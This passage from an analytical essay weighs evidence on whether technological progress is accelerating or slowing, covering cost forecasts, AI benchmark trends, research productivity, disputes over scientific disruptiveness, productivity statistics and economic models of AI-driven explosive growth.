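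Cost records are better suited to that test. Farmer and Lafond chose many past dates, forecast later costs from the previous five years of changes, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts for the 53 technologies with a statistically significant improvement. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. Nintil's *No great technological stagnation* describes a similar pattern in energy technology, citing measurements by the engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee. In their measurements, progress was fairly steady, with a few plateaus but no general slowdown since the 1970s.

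So within most technologies, the rate of improvement changes little for decades. The average rate across technologies can still rise if a larger share of spending goes to the fast ones. If 5% of spending goes to technologies that improve by 40% a year and the rest to technologies that improve by 3%, the average is just under 5%. If the share of the fast technologies grows to 20%, the average exceeds 10%. Hanson's sum of exponentials accelerates in this way. But as computing gets cheaper, its share of spending grows only if people buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises.

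It is also unclear whether time drives these trends. Under Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer who proposed it in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that it predicted costs almost exactly as well as a steady exponential in time. This is expected if production grows exponentially, because the two rules then give the same curve. For this reason, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, warn that forecasters need to examine how time relates to measures of effort such as cumulative production.

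Under the rule that ties costs to production, progress slows when the market stops growing and speeds up when factories expand faster, while under the rule that ties costs to time alone, neither change affects it. A constant rate of progress over forty years may therefore show only that production grew steadily over that period.

### Technologies that stopped improving

Even long trends can end. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers eleven series, with 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus. The periods of progress lasted between 5 and 78 years, with an average of 20, and many of the plateaus lasted for decades. The group looked for visible changes in the charts without statistical analysis, so another observer might count differently.

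In Lienhard's data, the speed of aircraft increased tenfold every thirty years, and a Lockheed jet reached 2,070 miles per hour in 1965. At that rate of growth, aircraft would have exceeded 200,000 miles per hour sixty years later. Lienhard doubted that people still had much reason to go faster, because starting, stopping and turning already took up so much of a journey. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as those of the 1960s. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was expensive and noisy and used a lot of fuel, and no supersonic airliner replaced it.

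Airliners now burn much less fuel per passenger and crash far less often than they used to, so speed alone understates aviation's progress. Judging a technology only by a measure that is still improving is the opposite mistake.

Lienhard was more hopeful about land vehicles, whose speed had followed his trend for more than 160 years, but the trend has not held since 1965. If it had continued from that year's 614 miles per hour, the land speed record would have reached about 2,200 by 2026. The record has risen only to 763, which a British jet car reached in 1997.

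### AI tests with a maximum score

Artificial intelligence is the newest technology with a performance record. Researchers often measure its performance by the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. This percentage cannot exceed 100, so it has to level off, like the efficiency of a steam engine.

A simple model shows the effect. Let every extra unit of ability multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by 2.7. Then

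score = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If ability increases by the same amount every year, the score follows a logistic curve. The table compares this steady case with an accelerating case and a slowing case. In all three, ability starts 4 units below the difficulty of the test. It then rises by 2 units a year in the steady case, by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units in successive years in the accelerating case, and by 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 units in the slowing case.

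| Year | Steady progress | Accelerating progress | Slowing progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.8% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 94% |

In every column, the score rises steeply in the middle and then flattens, so neither the rise nor the flattening is evidence of whether AI progress is accelerating or slowing.

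Epoch AI, a research institute, tries to avoid this problem with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, with a formula much like the one above. Results from models that took both an easy test and a hard one put the two tests on a common scale. Once the best models get nearly everything right on an old test, the harder tests determine their position. The index has no maximum, but it needs a supply of tests that the best models still partly fail. It also relies on one number to summarise what a model can do, although a model may be much better at mathematics than at office work.

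In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The pace has since been roughly steady. Epoch estimates from data up to September 2026 that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

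So far the rate seems to have risen once and then stayed constant. Nagy and colleagues could not distinguish this pattern from a hyperbola, even in much longer series. Two years at the new rate are too few to rule out further acceleration.

The index has no natural zero, so percentage growth in it is meaningless. If each point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, a constant gain of 15 points a year is already exponential growth in those odds. Superexponential growth in the odds would appear as a yearly gain in points that keeps rising.

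### The length of tasks that AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so growth seems to have sped up. But in March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months (about 128 days) for a stricter METR measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. This is faster than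 the pace since 2019, but it does not suggest that doubling times have kept shrinking below 89 days.

METR can no longer measure the strongest models well with its current tasks. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with a value of at least 16 hours, and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The limit comes from using a fixed set of tasks, since task length has no maximum in principle.

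The unit may also exaggerate acceleration, as kilometres per litre do. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is then 0.69 divided by its rate of fatal mistakes per hour. If developers reduce that rate by the same percentage every year, task length grows exponentially. If they reduce it by the same amount every year, from 0.7 to 0.6 to 0.5 per hour, task length follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite after seven years, even though reliability improves at a constant pace. To tell these cases apart, researchers need tasks long enough that the best models still fail at them.

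## Patents, research effort and productivity as signs of slowing

Records of individual technologies show how fast products improved, but not how many inventors that took or how much the economy gained. Researchers who suspect a general slowdown have looked at innovations and patents per head, growth per researcher, citations between scientific papers, and productivity statistics. Most of these measures are ratios, and some fall only because the denominator grows quickly.

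### Innovations per head since 1453

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, concluded that innovation had peaked in 1873. He started with a published list of 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology, kept the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, and divided the number in each year by the world's population.

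He reasoned that innovations per head should rise exponentially if technology had no limit, because each generation has more technology to build on, but should follow a bell curve if there was a limit. He fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth, to the years from 1453 to 2003. The fit implied that the world had reached 85% of the economic limit of technology by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. It also implied that innovations per head would fall below the highest rate of the Dark Ages by 2024.

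Multiplying his curve by population gives the total number of innovations, which followed a different path.

| Year | Events per billion people | World population (billions) | Events in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 16 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 1980 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 41 |
| 2004 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 34 |
| 2024 (forecast) | 2.9 | 8.0 | 23 |

On Huebner's curve, the yearly number of innovations nearly doubled after 1873 and peaked around 1980. Even his "Dark Age" rate for 2024 would mean slightly more innovations that year than in 1873. He acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but population had grown faster.

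The speed of technological progress depends more on the total number of innovations than on the number per head, because everyone can use the same idea. Innovations per head measure how hard it is for an average person to contribute something new. Even that interpretation is uncertain, because much of the population growth took place in poor countries where few people had the chance to do research. Modis (2005) made this objection in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, arguing that the people who produce innovations had become a smaller share of the world's population.

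Huebner anticipated the problem and also counted patents granted to US residents per head. This rate peaked in 1916 and then declined, with an upswing in the 1990s. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, notes that by 1999 it had recovered to 75% of the peak. It kept rising, and in 2019 US residents received about 167,000 patents on inventions, or roughly 500 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 at the 1916 peak. Patents per head therefore no longer fit the bell curve. But the recovery doesn't prove that Americans became more inventive because, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out, patent law also changed a lot.

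The same article mentions a better argument for Huebner's list of events. His index correlates strongly (0.865) with figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, so the result doesn't depend on one pair of compilers. Historians may still share a bias, as with the milestone lists. They may need decades to recognise which recent discoveries were important, which would make the latest years look less inventive than they were. Huebner thought his list favoured recent years instead, because it has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions.

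The futurist John Smart, who expects a Singularity, accepted that the decline might be real but interpreted it differently. In a review quoted in the MetaFilter post *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he suggested that innovation started by people may level off as they get richer, because they turn to personal growth once technology meets most of their needs. He thought progress could meanwhile continue inside machines, where people hardly notice it. His explanation would reconcile Huebner's curve with continued acceleration, but it needs a separate measure of the progress that Huebner's list leaves out.

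### How much growth each researcher produces

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress with the effort behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage growth in technology divided by the number of researchers. The number of researchers is research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that equipment and salaries count in the same unit.

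"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured technology in the US economy as a whole by total factor productivity, the output produced from a given amount of labour and capital. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by almost half. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year.

The same data give an estimate of φ, the exponent in the idea equation that describes how existing technology affects new invention. If twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas (λ = 1), research productivity is proportional to A^(φ − 1), where A is the level of technology. Every 1% improvement in technology then lowers research productivity by (1 − φ)%, which gives

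φ = 1 − (yearly fall in research productivity)/(growth rate of technology)

For the whole economy, φ is 1 − 5.1/1.65, or about −2.1.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Growth of technology per year | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | since the 1930s | −5.1% | 1.65% | −2.1 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 35% | 0.8 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 1.4% | −3.5 |
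| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 1.2% | −2.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 0.9% | −2.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | 1.4% | 1.9 |

The crop figures include research on both seeds and crop protection. Cotton is an exception only on this broad definition, because its research productivity fell by 3.4% a year when only seed research is counted.

In medicine, the number of new drugs approved per unit of research fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. Another measure, the years of life saved from a disease per scientific publication about it, fell by 1.2% a year for cancer and 3.7% for heart disease. This second measure is harder to interpret because it also depends on how many people still die of the disease and on changes outside medicine, such as less smoking.

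Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet the implied φ is much higher for chips. This is because chip density, the number of transistors that fit on a given area, grew about twenty times as fast as productivity in the economy. Each doubling of density made further percentage gains only slightly harder, but density doubled so many times that research productivity still fell a lot.

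### Steady growth with falling research productivity

A growth rate stays constant if the number of researchers rises as fast as research productivity falls. Chip density doubled about every two years for more than four decades, but sustaining that pace took over 18 times as many researchers by the end as it had in the early 1970s.

The idea equation gives a rough estimate of how chip density would have grown if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. With φ = 0.8, growth would have fallen from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014, and density would have risen about 1,000-fold over the period instead of more than 3 million-fold.

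Technology can therefore keep advancing at the same pace while research productivity falls, but only if research effort keeps growing. In the US economy as a whole, research effort grew by 4.3% a year, much faster than the population, and productivity growth still fell.

If people do the research, research effort cannot grow faster than the population forever. Once it grows only at the population's rate, n, the idea equation implies that technology grows in the long run at a rate of n/(1 − φ). With φ = −2.1, a population growing by 1% a year would support technology growth of only 0.3% a year, less than a fifth of the average since the 1930s. With φ = 0.8, the same population would support 5% a year. So the long-run forecast depends heavily on which field we treat as typical.

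### What the ratio leaves open

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the 2017 draft of Bloom and colleagues' paper, questions using a constant growth rate as the benchmark. If a fixed number of plant breeders raise yields by two bushels per acre every year, their research productivity falls by the paper's definition, because two bushels is a shrinking percentage of the rising yield.

This objection matters a great deal for chips. If density rose 3 million-fold while percentage growth per researcher fell by a factor of 18, each researcher was adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors at the end as at the start. The objection matters much less for the whole economy. Technology rose by a factor of only about 3.3 over the period, so the absolute improvement per researcher still fell by a factor of about 12. If φ is below zero, absolute improvement per researcher is shrinking,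 not just percentage growth.

The ratio also doesn't show why research productivity fell. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, argues that *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* mainly shows that science has become less efficient, which could happen even if ideas were as easy to find as before. One possible explanation is that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. Another is that researchers must learn more before they reach the frontier, which leaves less time for original work. A third is that universities and funding agencies have become worse at supporting research, in which case reforms could raise productivity again.

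The slowdown could also arise after invention, as ideas are brought to market. Fort and colleagues (2025), in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. The link between patents and firm growth was fairly stable, but the part of growth unrelated to patents had declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, for the reasons that made Huebner's series hard to interpret. But total factor productivity is an indirect measure too, because it depends on competition, regulation and how quickly firms adopt inventions, as well as on research.

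### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Researchers can use citations to study research without relying on productivity statistics. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that scientific papers and patents had become much less "disruptive". They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with the CD index, which measures whether later work replaces or builds on what came before.

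To score a paper, one looks at the papers published in the following five years and counts

- F, those that cite the paper but none of its references
- B, those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
- R, those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself

CD index = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

If later authors cite a paper but not the work it drew on, the paper scores close to 1, because it seems to have made the older work unnecessary. If they usually cite both, the score is negative. A paper with F = 7, B = 3 and R = 10 scores 4/20, or 0.2.

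Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Scores for patents also fell sharply between 1980 and 2010.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues traced most of this decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. The 2023 data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score. A bug in the plotting software left them out of the charts that would have revealed them, although the averages included them.

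Holst and colleagues checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. In the original documents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such entries became rarer over time, which can lower the average score by itself. For example, if 10% of old papers get a false score of 1 and the rest average 0.02, the overall average is 0.12. If the share of false scores later drops to 2%, the average drops to 0.04, even though no paper's true score has changed.

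Removing all entries with a score of 1 almost eliminated the decline in the paper data and substantially reduced the decline for patents. This test overcorrects, because it also removes any entries that deserved the top score. A fairer test keeps them but adds a term to the statistical model that marks entries without references. Holst and colleagues judged that the decline in the paper data also disappeared in this test.

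Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They ran the same model on their own data and found that a decline of 0.082 remained for papers and 0.155 for patents. They consider the decline for papers large because it is roughly equal to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also pointed out that the critics' own table shows a statistically significant decline.

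They also object to SciSciNet, the open database that the critics used for part of their analysis. About a fifth of the entries they could match to another database were not research. The sample included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, none of which would be expected to cite earlier research. The original 2023 study used Web of Science, a commercial database that contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked. Web of Science recorded references correctly for 45 of those, and the study had excluded the other three.

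This is a good defence of the original data, but the average still depends heavily on a small share of papers. Park and colleagues report that 4.3% of the papers in their data score 1. If the average score is 0.040, the other 95.7% must average roughly zero. The remaining decline of 0.082, which also reflects other statistical adjustments, is about a fifth of the falls reported in 2023. A real but much smaller decline would fit most of what both sides found.

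Nature published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. By then the critique had a softer title, which said that the errors "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' team, says in a statement from their university (VUB, 2026) that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 100 studies that support a decline, some of which don't use citations. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) took no side and wrote that the exchange had not settled the matter. In *Meta Morsels 3*, from late October, Curry (2026) still considered it unresolved but saw signs of a possible compromise.

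Other critics question the index even when the data are complete. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, whose work The Economist describes in *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, argue that scores fall automatically as papers cite more work, because a paper with a longer reference list is more likely to cite at least one of any earlier paper's references. After correcting for this, they found that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) found that many citations were missing from the patent data. After restoring them, the researchers found that disruptiveness was rising in several fields linked to information technology.

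The index can also give famous discoveries low scores. In 1974, two teams independently announced the same new particle in the same issue of a physics journal, and their papers cited each other. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*, reports that these mutual citations moved both papers from the top few percent of scores to the bottom 1%. Later authors cited the two papers together, which the formula counts as evidence that neither was disruptive. In the social sciences, high scores often reflect relabelled ideas or missing citations instead of breakthroughs, according to a study by Newig and colleagues summarised in *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026).

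Even a real decline in average disruptiveness would not show that breakthroughs have become rarer. The number of papers has grown enormously, but the 2023 study found that the number of highly disruptive ones per year had stayed roughly constant. The average fell because the total number of papers grew, just as Huebner's innovations per head fell because the population grew. A constant number of breakthroughs a year would rule out acceleration in their number without showing a decline.

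### Steady income growth and a peak in productivity

American income per head has grown at a steady rate of close to 2% a year since 1870, which is evidence against continually accelerating growth, but also against a long decline in growth.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, nevertheless found a clear peak. His book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) divides the record into three periods:

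| Period | Output per person | Output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% a year | 1.8% a year |
| 1920–1970 | 2.4% a year | 2.8% a year |
| 1970–2014 | 1.8% a year | 1.6% a year |

Growth in output per person changed less than growth in output per hour because people changed how much they worked. Between 1920 and 1970, Americans took part of their productivity gains as free time by working shorter weeks. After 1970, more women took paid jobs, which kept income per person growing even though output per hour rose more slowly. Income growth can therefore stay steady while productivity growth rises and falls. Total factor productivity growth peaked even more sharply than growth in output per hour, averaging about 0.5% a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.9% from 1920 to 1970, and 0.6% or 0.7% after that.

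Gordon attributes the peak to a group of inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electric power and the internal combustion engine. Adapting factories, roads and homes to them took decades, so the largest gains came after 1920. He argues that many of these gains could happen only once. Running water, for example, freed households from carrying water, and no later invention can save that labour again. Computers and the Internet brought a second, smaller rise in productivity growth from about 1996 to 2004.

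The history is well documented, but it doesn't rule out a later group of inventions having a similar effect. Nobody in 1870 could have listed the uses of electricity. Gordon forecast that output per person would grow by 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2040. In the first decade it grew by more than 1.5% a year, about twice the forecast rate but still slower than in the mid-twentieth century.

Recent US productivity growth still looks weak by historical standards. According to Ritter, output per head grew by about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999, and 1.4% since 2000. Ritter wrote in November 2026 that, apart from the boom around 2000, average productivity growth has stayed near the low level that began in 1973. If output per head had grown by 2% a year since 2000, it would now be about a sixth higher. That is a large shortfall, but the economy fell further below its long-run path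 in the 1930s and later caught up, so it is too early to be sure that the path itself has changed.

The World Bank study *Global Productivity* (2021) found that global growth in output per worker fell from 2.8% in 2007 to 1.4% in 2016 and stayed below 2% in the following two years. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew slightly more than 3% a year in 2024 and 2025. Population grew by just under 1% a year, so output per head grew by more than 2%, similar to the 2010s. World growth is a weaker guide to the pace of invention than American growth because it includes poorer countries catching up.

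### Improvements that price statistics miss

To calculate productivity growth, statisticians divide the money value of output by a price index, which removes the effect of inflation. If the index misses an improvement in quality, it overstates inflation, and the productivity figures understate growth.

William Nordhaus measured this error for light in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). Ordinary price indices track what people buy to produce light, such as candles, lamp oil and electricity. When people switch from one to another, the index usually treats the new product as a separate good and does not capture that it gives far more light for the money. Nordhaus instead calculated the price of the light itself.

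In 1800 a worker had to work more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of candlelight, about as much light as a 100-watt bulb gives in 35 minutes. In 1992 the same amount of light from a compact fluorescent lamp took less than half a second of work to buy. A conventional price index would have overstated the change in the price of light by a factor of roughly 1,000 over those two centuries, or 3.6% a year.

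Few goods have improved as much as light, so the error for the whole economy must be much smaller. But even a large error need not affect the dispute about acceleration, since

true growth = measured growth + error

Errors in measuring growth can create a false slowdown or hide a real one only if the size of the error changes. If statisticians had missed one percentage point of growth in every year of the last century, any slowdown in the figures would still have the same timing and size after correction. Gordon finds that growth in output per hour fell from 2.8% to 1.6% a year. For true growth to have been steady, statisticians would have to have missed 1.2 points more per year after 1970 than before.

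People who believe that the slowdown is an illusion therefore need evidence that price indices have become less accurate. Free online services such as search engines and maps are their best candidate, because these add little to measured output. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculated in 2017 that US output in 2015 was about $3 trillion lower than it would have been without the slowdown after 2004. This was far more than most estimates of the uncounted value of such services. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found that official figures had also missed large improvements in computers before the slowdown. Correcting both periods made the slowdown slightly worse, because the earlier error was larger.

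A constant error in measured growth affects the estimate of φ, because the estimate depends on the size of the growth rate as well as its trend. If technology in the US economy really grew one percentage point faster than measured throughout the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, φ would be about −0.8 instead of −2.1. Research effort growing by 1% a year would then support long-run technology growth of about 0.55% a year, compared with 0.3% on the official figures.

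## Whether machines that do research could restart the acceleration

If every researcher is a person, research effort cannot grow faster than the population in the long run. Machines that could do the same work would remove this limit, because a company could add more of them as soon as it could pay for them.

Such machines would also restore Kremer's loop between people and ideas. That loop stopped working because families had fewer children as they got richer, but companies tend to buy more machines as they get richer. Better technology would raise output, companies would spend some of that output on more machines, and the machines would invent better technology.

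### Growth when machines do all the work

In today's economy, more machines add less and less to output if the number of workers stays the same. As Davidson explains, once the workers have their hands full running the machines they already have, another machine adds very little. If machines ran themselves, twice as many of them would produce twice as much:

Y = A·K

K is capital, which here includes the machines that replace workers, and A is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. If people save a share s of output and spend it on more machines, then

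dK/dt = sY = sAK

Capital therefore grows at the rate sA. If A is constant, growth is exponential, even though nobody works. If A rises, the growth rate rises too.

The table assumes that people save a quarter of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Output per unit of capital (A) | Growth of capital per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 0.6 | 10% | 6.9 years |
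| 1.2 | 25% | 2.8 years |
| 2.4 | 55% | 1.3 years |

The first row roughly matches today's economy, in which capital is worth three to four years of output. For capital to grow by 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, A would have to be 1.4, meaning machines would produce goods worth as much as themselves in under nine months. While A is rising, output grows faster than the table shows, because its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of capital and A.

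### Davidson's forecast of 2021

Davidson wrote his study for Open Philanthropy, where Roodman also worked. Their colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated that AI had about a 50% chance of making the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year by 2050, and about an 80% chance by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave a strong reason to reject estimates this high and concluded that it did not.

His main argument is historical. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He attributes this acceleration to the loop between people and ideas, which the demographic transition broke in about 1880. He expects AI that can replace human labour to restore the loop. He also found that the models economists use to explain modern, steady growth typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour.

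The economists in the most thorough survey Davidson could find disagreed. All of them were at least 90% sure that output per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, and their average forecast was 2.1%. Davidson gave the survey limited weight because the participants rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, saw growth figures only for the twentieth century, and were not prompted to think about AI or asked directly about explosive growth.

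In June 2021, Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". He also considered stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers, and machines might not take their place. His forecast therefore depends mostly on what AI will be able to do, and he made it more than a year before ChatGPT's release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits him with a later model of how an AI takeoff would unfold, one of the first formal ones, and builds on a more general theory that he and others developed in 2026.

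### Tasks that machines cannot do

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Suppose that making a product takes a fixed amount of work on each of several tasks, one after another. Machines take over a share f of the work and do it x times as fast as people. Production then speeds up by a factor of

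1/[(1 − f) + f/x]

| Share of work automated | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If people still do half the work, even infinitely fast machines can only double output. Automation can also go on for centuries without accelerating growth. If machines are very fast and the share of work left to people halves every 20 years, output doubles every 20 years, which is steady growth of 3.5% a year. For growth to accelerate, each halving has to take less time than the one before.

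Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks "weak links". In their model, machines gradually take over both production and research. Growth accelerates, but slowly, because the tasks still left to people hold back the rest.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes the same problem using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If the elasticity is above 1, firms use more and more of the input getting cheaper, and that input's share of total cost rises towards 100%. If it is below 1, the scarce input takes a growing share, and further improvements in computers eventually stop mattering to the economy.

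He simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages also rise by 200% a year in year 80, although workers by then receive only a tiny share of output.

Growth also depends on what consumers buy, because fast-improving goods such as phones cannot replace others such as food. Growth would speed up if spending shifted towards the goods that improve fastest. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

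Weak links are good evidence against a sudden acceleration while people still do much of the work, but weaker evidence once they don't. The argument for explosive growth assumes machines that can replace people in nearly every task, including physical ones. In the table above, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit tenfold. The remaining limits on growth would then be land, energy and minerals, or tasks that people insist on leaving to other people.

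### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that research productivity has been falling in many fields. If machines run into the same difficulty, each improvement in AI will make the next one harder, and an intelligence explosion will not last. He also argues that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in their rating.

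The chess example depends on the unit used to measure skill. A fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so when the rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially. Falling research productivity is a more serious problem, but whether it stops the acceleration depends on how fast the number of machine researchers grows.

Kremer's condition for a singularity, φ + λθ > 1, also applies to machines, but θ now describes how strongly research effort responds to technology. If production needs inputs that nobody can build more of, such as land, θ is 1 divided by those inputs' share in production. The table sets λ to 1 and uses the two values of φ implied by Bloom and colleagues' data, −2.1 for the US economy and 0.8 for computer chips.

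| Share of fixed inputs | θ | φ + λθ for the US economy | φ + λθ for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| 33% | 3 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.9 | 10.8 |

Even with the pessimistic value of φ, growth accelerates towards a singularity once fixed inputs make up less than about 32% of production. When that share is zero, so that Y = A·K, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas only delays the singularity.

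Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger when combined with weak links. The table assumes that the share of fixed inputs stays constant. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, their share rises as everything else gets cheaper, so it could rise back above 32% and end the acceleration. Machine researchers might also duplicate each other's work, especially if they are copies of the same program. If this lowered λ from 1 to 0.3, the threshold for the US value of φ would drop from 32% to about 10%.

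### Experiments, energy and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the time that automation takes. They judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think anyone could be highly confident of it. The questions they left open include how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would slow production.

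Many of these objections are about time. A drug trial has to last long enough for side effects to appear, and a power station takes years to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero.

Suppose every generation of AI designs a successor twice as capable. If each generation takes a year, capability doubles every year and growth is exponential. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many generations fit into ten years. But if no generation can take less than a month, the acceleration ends at twelve doublings a year.

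A minimum generation time therefore rules out a literal singularity in this example, but still allows capability to grow about 4,000-fold a year. Such a minimum would be a stronger objection to explosive growth in the whole economy if new factories and power stations still took years to build.

Nordhaus replies that people can reduce the energy a task requires. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, needed roughly ten trillion times as much power as a modern desktop for the same rate of calculation. He thinks using less material and making things smaller could overcome physical limits on growth. That has worked for calculation, but heating a house or smelting steel takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the design.

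### How strong the loop is in AI research

AI companies may be the first to complete the feedback loop, because their product can help develop its own successor. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that an explosion isn't guaranteed even if AI does all the research, because its improvements may be too small to sustain the process.

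They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any increase in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training. The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. One simple measure of it is how long it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2 (2019). By that measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

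Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, which is the effect that φ measures. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for new algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

φ + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

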